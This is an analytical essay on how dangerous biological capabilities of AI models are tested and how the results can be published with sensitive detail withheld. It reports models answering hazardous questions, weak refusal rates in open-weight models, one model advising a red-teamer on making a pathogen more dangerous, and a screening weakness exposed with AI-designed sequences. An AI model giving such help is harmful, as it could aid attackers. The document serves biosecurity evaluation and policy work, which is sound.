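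WMDP is better at ruling out dangerous capability than at establishing it. Li and colleagues explain that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. The test therefore became less useful as scores rose. GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the questions correctly, while studies of several models found no significant uplift over the internet, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). By mid-2025, leading models had largely saturated WMDP, scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

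### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, is much harder. Its 279 questions ask what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or how to make it work, and virologists wrote them so that nobody could find the answers online. A typical question has 4 to 10 statements, and the model or person has to pick all the correct ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would get it right about 3% of the time.

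Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The best model at the time outperformed 94% of them. But each expert answered only some of the test's questions, so their average isn't strictly comparable with the score of a model that answered all of them. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask a colleague, which virologists would normally do when an experiment fails.

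The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Beam's developers also left out the 172 questions that need images. Their result therefore rests on the 107 text questions and doesn't cover problems that a virologist would diagnose visually.

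SecureBio restricts access to the VCT, which no government has classified. The restriction protects the test from leaking into training data but leaves some evaluators without it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* relied on public benchmarks because its evaluators had no access to the VCT, a better test. It still concluded that current models may need stronger safeguards, but it based this on tests the evaluators knew were weak proxies.

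A high model score also doesn't show what a novice could do with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet.

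The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. A model's own score therefore overestimates what a beginner can achieve with it today, though perhaps not what a practised user can. The study has some weaknesses. Ten people without science backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and some participants had experience evaluating language models, which a typical novice wouldn't have. SecureBio and Scale AI, whose staff ran the study, both build tests like these professionally.

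The VCT may eventually stop being informative about new models, as WMDP has. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The study found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide any information about new models. Some hard tasks still do, and the recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that should, in theory, be relevant to real risks. These gains are a reason for more concern about newer models, but the link between those tasks and an attack is still an inference.

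### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site's trial, whose result forecasters had tried to predict, tested people at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in summer 2025, without their safety classifiers.

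The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a well-equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols and no instruction except in safety. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

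| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks, as the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, as forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial does not show that AI made no difference, because with so few successes it was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of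 detecting a doubling of the odds. A similar trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model (the other two were using a pipette accurately and measuring genetic material). The model estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The model's estimated ratio for completing the whole core sequence was 1.32, so small advantages didn't appear to multiply from stage to stage as they do in the five-stage example. This may be because the same capable people tended to succeed at everything.

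At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded, and people with AI finished the cell task about six days sooner. This matters for risk because an attacker who is not limited to eight weeks might eventually finish what these participants started.

The trial probably overstates what the participants could have done on their own, because they didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task and split up the workflow. But the participants weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only four hours of training in how to use AI. Two in five people in the AI group never gave the model a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better models have appeared since, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result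 as a worst-case estimate.

This trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models don't explain why novices gained so much more at a computer than in the laboratory. One ratio measures accuracy and the other measures completed tasks, and the participants also differed. Still, the most likely explanation is that answering questions about laboratory work is an imperfect proxy for doing it, a limitation researchers found without needing classified information.

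### DualChem and the choice to refuse

DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, tests chemistry, but the method Scale and CAISSI used to build it could be copied for biology. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of risks, while Scale contributed its experience of building tests. This first test came out about 20 months after the partnership began in February 2025.

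The test consists of 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Most of the roughly 30 models that Scale tested got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Scale's research lead said one aim was to study how much models could help a novice, but the reported scores are for models alone and so don't measure that. Without a score for human chemists, it is also hard to know whether 67% is high.

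Scale's researchers expected models to refuse questions with high risk and low benefit, and to answer those with low risk and high benefit, but they found no such relationship. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered.

Whether a model refuses dangerous requests is a separate question from whether it can answer them, and it affects which attackers benefit. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a refusal test of 52 models using 542 prompts. The share of prompts refused, among those that models should refuse, ranged from less than a tenth to nearly all, and no model with public weights refused even half. A capability test on a model without its safeguards may therefore describe an open model fairly well, but it overstates what most people can get from the best-protected closed models.

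Scale keeps the DualChem questions private so that models can't learn them. CAISSI's official role is in unclassified evaluation, and the published account doesn't indicate whether anyone used classified knowledge to choose the questions. If someone did, outsiders would have trouble telling. That may appeal to officials, because a general instruction such as "include more questions about purification" could improve a test without disclosing the reason.

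### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about these tests concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that cells are unhealthy, or notice that she has contaminated a dish. If attacks depend on skills like these, a model that can only produce words might not help much, however well it scores on written tests.

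At the end of 2024, sceptics could point to several studies that had found little evidence that AI increases biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four of them. The first, from 2023, warned that chatbots might make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it had fewer than 13 participants and did not compare chatbots with the internet. A RAND study with 45 people and an OpenAI study with 100 made that comparison and found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported a minor uplift from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for readers to judge it.

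Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time didn't pose an immediate risk and that evaluators should study the whole chain from an attacker's intention to the release of a biological agent. The second conclusion holds up better today than the first, because the studies they reviewed tested models that are now long out of date, and a small study that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that there is none. Some of the group worked for Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models, though others worked at universities.

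In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight developers had reported. They found that the tests neither gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons nor ruled it out. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards. They considered the VCT more informative than WMDP, whose questions often reminded them of a science quiz.

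Ho and Berg were also suspicious of how much developers left out. In its account of an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, for instance, Anthropic set a danger threshold at five times the score of people who used only the internet. That score was 25%, so the threshold would have been 125%, which makes sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't give the range. Ho and Berg reasonably doubt that publishing the range would help an attacker.

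In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that reliance on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian extremist who made explosives without formal training, and past efforts to write down every step of producing a virus. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged their instructions accurate. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, a version released that June, adds that existing benchmarks overlook how much AI can help people who are already skilled.

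The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that models can already guide a motivated user to a weapon. Nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory, and a novice may still fail with accurate instructions. The Norwegian also worked with chemicals and didn't have to keep living cells healthy for weeks. But his case does show that a determined amateur can do more than specialists expect, and studies with paid volunteers are bad at measuring determination.

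*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, argues that most assessments give too much weight to explicit knowledge and too little to tacit knowledge. It argues that a weapons programme also needs people and equipment that keep working together from one stage to the next. No existing test measures whether they would.

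The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This fits Brent and McKelvey's argument. Most people failed at the complete sequence of tasks, as Brent and McKelvey's opponents would predict. But one reason was that models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and ingredients. Those are mistakes in explicit knowledge, which later models may stop making. Progress in AI would be less worrying if the failures had come from poor manual skill.

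### How Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

Developers have to make decisions before researchers settle this argument. Anthropic uses two thresholds in its 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. CB-1 covers giving people with a basic technical background significant help towards a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 covers helping experts or well-resourced groups towards a novel one.

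Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 treated Mythos 5 as though it had crossed CB-1, because the company wasn't sure that it hadn't. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. This rule makes sense when a mistaken reassurance would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards, and it means a weak test can still justify caution. But it also makes the tests less important, since almost no result from a capable model could rule out the danger.

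Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, though it acknowledged that the decision was close and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company's tests had moved from single questions to long, multi-step tasks. In the work that Anthropic timed, the model cut the time needed from 580 hours to 16. Access to the model mattered more than specialist knowledge, and the two best teams were generalists.

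That result is hard to fit into thresholds that depend on who the attacker is. If generalists with a model can outperform specialists, the people CB-1 describes may be able to attempt some of what CB-2 describes. Like the VCT scores, the speed-up measures intellectual work. The remaining bench work might still take months, and a plan written in 16 hours may fail at the first attempt.

Anthropic evidently applied different burdens of proof to the two thresholds. For CB-1, it treated doubt as enough reason to consider the model dangerous, whereas for CB-2 it counted a close call as not crossing the threshold. This difference had less practical effect than it might have had, because Anthropic gave Fable 5, the public version, broad biological filters anyway. When these filters are triggered in the chat service, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

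Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 said the company was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. The company's best estimates came from a probabilistic model, and it had paid for longer studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge. Anthropic did not publish the scoring guide for its weapons acquisition trial, so outsiders had to trust the company on both how well participants did and what the scores meant.

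Meta's labels are similar to other companies' but mean different things, which can confuse readers who compare them. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), CB1 refers to medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 to high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people. The report covers a programming model whose weights Meta released. Meta compared it with three other open models, found that it did no better on the biological and chemical tests, and concluded that its release wouldn't add meaningfully to the risk.

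This comparison avoids the hardest inference, how a test score relates to an attack, because Meta only needed to know that the new model scored no higher than existing ones. But the comparison can't show that the existing models are safe. If every company reasons this way, each release can look harmless next to the last while overall capability rises through small improvements that fall within the margin of error. Meta also didn't test what would happen if someone retrained the model to be harmful, which anyone with the weights can try.

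### What a classified test could add

A government with access to old weapons files could improve these tests in at least three ways. It could choose better tasks. If the files showed that three groups gave up at the purification stage and none had trouble growing the organism, an evaluator would spend less time on cell culture, even though it is a convenient proxy. The government could also ask questions that are too hazardous for civilians to write down, and it could mark the answers against unpublished results. A civilian expert might judge a model's suggestion implausible even though a secret programme had already made it work.

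A classified test might be most useful as a check on the public tests. Officials could repeat the comparison Li and colleagues made with their 122 questions, but with a much wider gap in sensitivity between the two tests. If 20 models ranked in nearly the same order on the VCT and on a classified test, developers could rely on the VCT with more confidence. If two models both scored 40% on the VCT, but one scored 50% and the other 10% on the classified test, the VCT would be failing to measure something important. The comparison would test only the first inference, from the proxy to the dangerous task, but that is the inference civilians are least able to check.

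Private evaluators can already partly measure dangerous capability. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons, and Meta classes it as a test of high-risk capabilities, a step above the VCT. The novices studied by Zhang and colleagues did about four times as well on it with AI as without. A classified test would have to detect something this one misses to justify the loss of outside scrutiny.

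A secret test that officials built from the files of past programmes would also tend to focus on past threats. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues advise evaluators to test for dangerous capabilities, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, rather than for knowledge of listed pathogens. They argue that nobody can predict exactly how future attackers will misuse biology, and that a list can create unwarranted confidence. They were writing mainly about models trained on biological data, but their warning applies just as well to the secret test. It could help Anthropic with CB-1, which concerns known weapons, but would be less reliable for CB-2.

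A security clearance wouldn't remove the other limits. Government scientists could check a few of a model's suggestions in a secure laboratory if the work had a protective purpose, which private evaluators usually couldn't do. But those scientists are highly trained, so their success would be weak evidence of what novices could do. A larger version of the Active Site trial, with newer models and harmless materials, would probably reduce the uncertainty about novices more than any set of secret questions. Secret questions look more valuable for assessing states and well-funded groups, because the secret files describe some real weapons programmes.

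## Whether results can be released without the dangerous detail

A developer or government that finds a model gives dangerous help can publish the conclusion without the details an attacker would want, and show the full version to people it trusts. The US government tried to arrange this in 2011 for two papers on bird flu, but gave up within about four months.

### The bird flu papers

At the time, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Both teams had US government funding. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

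The manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government. The board had no legal power to stop publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). On 21 November 2011, after more than five weeks of argument, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. One member, Arturo Casadevall, disliked redaction in general but accepted it here because he decided that these experiments were too easy to repeat.

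The authors and journals reluctantly agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government provide a "written, transparent plan" for getting the details to all responsible scientists who asked for them (quoted in Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). In December, officials said they would try to set up a secure system.

When the board met again at the end of March 2012, officials said they couldn't share the details with some people and not others, so the papers had to be published in full or not at all. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the government accepted this advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

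Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send his revised paper to an American journal. He thought his work was basic research and therefore exempt, but he applied anyway. If he had sent it without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. The government granted the licence in late April, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported, and *Science* published the paper in June.

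Fouchier's employer went to court over whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper, and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling without settling the question, because Fouchier had already received his licence.

### Why restricted sharing failed

The compromise created a legal problem. WRVO Public Media's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the researchers lost the exemption for basic research when they agreed to limit access. Foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the revised papers only after the organisers obtained American and Dutch export licences, and they had to return their copies.

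Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health, gave the board two more reasons against selective sharing. Freedom-of-information laws in other countries might force a health ministry to release whatever it received. Selective sharing could also damage a new international agreement under which countries shared flu samples and information. Officials in Indonesia, where bird flu had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as the United States withholding results they needed.

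Ken Berns, a board member, also told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to run the system. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, later listed the practical questions that remained: who would hold the data, who would decide on requests and by what criteria, and how a university could keep the material confidential. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that his journal decided in 2012 that it would not generally redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. In 2015 and 2016 the journal had six papers that seemed to need a technical risk assessment, and it rejected none of them on those grounds.

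However, the board also had scientific reasons to change its mind. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority concluded that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, but the six dissenters thought Fouchier's would. All the members had read the same manuscripts, and their agenda included a classified briefing, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Any secret information they received did not resolve their disagreement.

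The episode is therefore weaker evidence against partial release than it first appears, because nobody tried it. Officials had a few months to invent an international system for two finished papers, one of which Fouchier had already described at a conference. Both the majority and the minority saw a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them. Several members still thought controlled access would have been the best outcome. But when the first paper came out, Campbell told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that he didn't think anyone would know what to do next time.

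### Tiered access to the DNA-screening data

Companies that make DNA to order often check whether a customer has asked for part of something dangerous, though Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) notes that most of this screening is voluntary and uneven. Microsoft researchers and their partners tested the screening software against sequences designed with AI and found a weakness. They helped the software's suppliers fix most of it before publishing the work in *Science* in October 2025, and left out of the paper the data and code that would help someone exploit what remained.

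The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, manages access to the withheld material. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material falls into three tiers of increasing hazard: summaries that pose little risk, sensitive technical data, and the most sensitive software. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for relaxing the restrictions later and for finding another custodian if IBBIS closes.

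| | Bird flu papers | DNA-screening paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custodian of the withheld material | None | IBBIS |
| Who decides on requests | Never settled | Expert committee |
| When the arrangement was made | Attempted after the authors had submitted their papers | Before publication |
| Repair before publication | Not possible | Largely done |
| Who most needed the details | Flu researchers and health officials in many countries | Mainly people who work on DNA screening |

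The last two rows show that the DNA paper was an easier case than the bird flu papers. A jailbreak of a model hosted on the developer's own servers is like the DNA paper, because the developer can repair the safeguards before publication. A finding that a model with public weights gives dangerous help is more like the bird flu papers.

A private custodian also avoids some of the problems that arose in 2012, since freedom-of-information laws mostly apply to governments. Export controls would still be a problem, because an American developer that deposited controlled test results in Geneva would be exporting them to Switzerland.

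The custodian also has to decide how many people to let read a report. Suppose that each reader has a 10% chance of noticing a serious mistake in it and a 1% chance of leaking it, and that these chances are independent.

| Readers | Chance that someone finds the mistake | Chance that someone leaks the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

With these invented numbers, the first 30 readers provide nearly all the scrutiny, and the next 70 mostly add risk. This is a fairly good argument for small groups of reviewers. It fails if the developer picks 30 people who think alike, because they may all miss the same mistake.

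Deciding who counts as a legitimate reader is also difficult, but biosecurity organisations have begun to work out criteria. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes setting access according to a tool's risk, and gives guidance on which users are legitimate and how to verify them. It covers access to AI tools, not test results, but a custodian of test results would have to answer much the same questions.

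### What developers and testers leave out

AI developers usually publish redacted results in a system card, with no custodian to whom the public can apply for the rest. The cards can still be informative. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported that the model responded safely in 73% of long test conversations about biological weapons when accessed through the company's programming interface, down from 94% for Fable 5. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that made its new model look worse. But without the conversations, outsiders can't tell whether the unsafe answers would have helped an attacker or were only less cautious than Anthropic wanted.

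Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports, most recently in August 2026, and removes some passages from the public version. The policy it adopted in February calls, in certain circumstances, for outside reviewers to see a version with few or no redactions. A reviewer whose version included the argument about biological risk but not the test results behind it could check the reasoning but not the results.

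UK AISI often reports results in aggregate. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and described how capabilities had changed over time, mostly without identifying which model had achieved which result. Withholding model names probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, and it avoids telling an attacker which model to choose. But readers can't use the report to check a developer's claim about a particular model.

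Aggregation can hide the reason for a score as well. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several biological tests into one number. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse more of the questions. Suppose one model answers every question and gets 60% right. Another would get 90% right if it answered them all, but it refuses a third of them at random. Both score 60%, though the second would be much more dangerous if someone got past its safeguards. Publishing the refusal rate alongside the score would reveal this difference at little risk.

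### A transcript that outsiders could not check

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was one of the six board members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. In 2026 the *New York Times* reported that an AI company had hired him to red-team a model. He said the model had advised him on making a well-known pathogen more dangerous and had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Published accounts did not name the company or the pathogen.

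In response to the newspaper's wider findings, Anthropic distinguished plausible-sounding text from what someone would need to act. That distinction is important, but readers couldn't tell which Relman had received. To find out, they would need to know whether the advice was correct, whether it was already in a review article, and whether it would have helped someone who knew less than he did. Relman is well qualified to judge the first two, but his alarm is weaker evidence on the third because he isn't a novice.

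There were good reasons not to print the transcript, but the company could have asked three other virologists to rate it separately for accuracy and novelty, and then published the ratings. It could also have given the model's version and the date of the test. Google replied to the same report that the transcripts from its Gemini model came from older versions. Readers could have judged that reply if they had known the dates.

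### How much an evaluator gets to see

External evaluators can check some claims on the public's behalf if developers give them enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Access to the developer's own test results | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
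| AL1 | Asking questions and reading answers, including from versions without safety training | Statements about the results | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retraining the model on the evaluator's own data and seeing how likely it was to choose each word | A detailed description of the methods | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internal calculations | Full reports and transcripts | Very large jumps, or when the release depends on the evaluation |

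In one example of an AL1 statement, OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. Giving such an assurance takes the developer almost no effort and reveals no biological details, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators at least 20 business days at every level, and longer at AL3. They note that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A short deadline can make the other kinds of access useless, since an evaluator can't properly check thousands of pages of transcripts in less than a week.

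The levels suit biology imperfectly. A virologist checking whether a model's advice was dangerous needs the transcripts, which are available only at AL3, but she has little use for the model's internal calculations, which developers worry could help someone copy the model. However, Charnock and colleagues say a company can offer different levels of access to different things, so it could give her AL1 access to the model and AL3 access to the results.

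The transcripts also contain the hazardous biology. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive passages that aren't central to the result, limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, and using confidentiality agreements. In a biological test, the sensitive passage is often the result itself, and in those cases strong security is better than redaction. The confidentiality agreement should also protect the evaluator's right to publish a conclusion, or the developer could use the agreement to suppress an unwelcome one.

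### What the law requires of a redaction

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all allow redactions. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

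| Rule | Permitted reasons for a redaction | Duty to explain it | What happens to the full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | The developer must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The developer keeps it for five years |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, or information that other laws protect | No comparable duty | The developer keeps it while the model is in use and for five more years; state officials can ask to see it |
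| EU code | Keeping safeguards effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information | No comparable duty | The EU's AI Office receives it, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove |

New York's legislature has since rewritten the RAISE Act to largely follow California's law, apparently including its approach to redactions. The 2025 version would have let officials read a developer's full safety protocol on request, except for anything federal law required the developer to remove.

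California's SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions, which at least lets readers distinguish a passage removed to protect the public from one removed to protect a trade secret. But a developer could probably comply with a sentence as vague as "we removed biological details for public safety". The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company published a reassuring average and redacted the one test that contradicted it, the state's attorney general might be able to use the unredacted text the company retained to show that the summary was misleading, but only if someone first suspected a problem.

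The EU code does the most to ensure that an official sees the full text, because the AI Office receives it without having to ask. But the code's exception for national security law matters a great deal for biology. If the US government classified the results of a joint test with an American developer, the developer would have to withhold them from the AI Office as well as the public. European regulators could then receive a report without its most important evidence.

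### What a public summary can safely state

Charnock and colleagues mention a template that lets developers describe their tests more fully without publishing anything that poses a security risk. A public summary could follow the same approach, because most of what a reader needs to judge a biological test is about the experiment and would not help anyone grow a pathogen.

| Item | Usually safe to publish | Usually better to withhold |
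| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | The attacker's training, resources and general aim | The pathogen, the route, and any intelligence behind the choice |
| Test design | The kind of task, the time allowed, the model's version, and whether its safeguards were on | The questions and the model's answers |
| Baseline | What the comparison group could use | Rarely anything |
| Sample | The number of people, tasks and attempts, and the participants' backgrounds | Participants' names |
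| Result range | The overall scores, the highest possible score, the margin of error and the danger threshold | Scores for each pathogen or each stage of an attack |
| Reviewer | Who checked the work, who paid them, what they saw, and whether they disagreed | Their detailed comments on dangerous answers |
| Type of redaction | What kind of material is missing, roughly how much, and why | The material itself |

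For an invented model, the summary might read:

> We tested whether the model helps biology graduates without training in virology to plan laboratory work with a known pathogen. Sixty graduates used the model with its safeguards off, and 60 used only the internet. Each had 12 hours. The group with the model scored an average of 48 out of 100, and the group with only the internet scored 31, a difference of 17 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 26). We had set the danger threshold at a difference of 30 points. We paid two outside virologists to read every answer. One agreed that the model was below the threshold, but the other thought the marking scheme gave too little credit for finding mistakes. We have removed the tasks, the answers and the scores for each stage, because they would show where the model helps most.

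An attacker would learn from this that the model helps somewhat, but the developer's decision to add safeguards would probably have revealed that anyway. A critic would learn much more. She could not repeat the test, but she could ask why the threshold was 30 points, whether 12 hours was long enough, and how the score would change under the second virologist's marking scheme.

Some results would need a vaguer summary. If a test covers only one narrow skill, even the overall score shows an attacker where the model is strong. The developer could combine that score with others, or publish it only after improving the safeguards. Michael Imperiale, who sat on the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, has similarly suggested slowing access to dangerous information for a time rather than releasing it immediately.

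Developers should choose what to publish before they run the test. After 2012, the American government similarly began to review risky biological research projects before funding them, instead of waiting for a finished manuscript. A developer that commits in advance to publishing its overall scores can't easily decide afterwards that an embarrassing one is too hazardous to publish. It should also agree with the reviewers that it may remove dangerous biological details from their statement but may not change their verdict.
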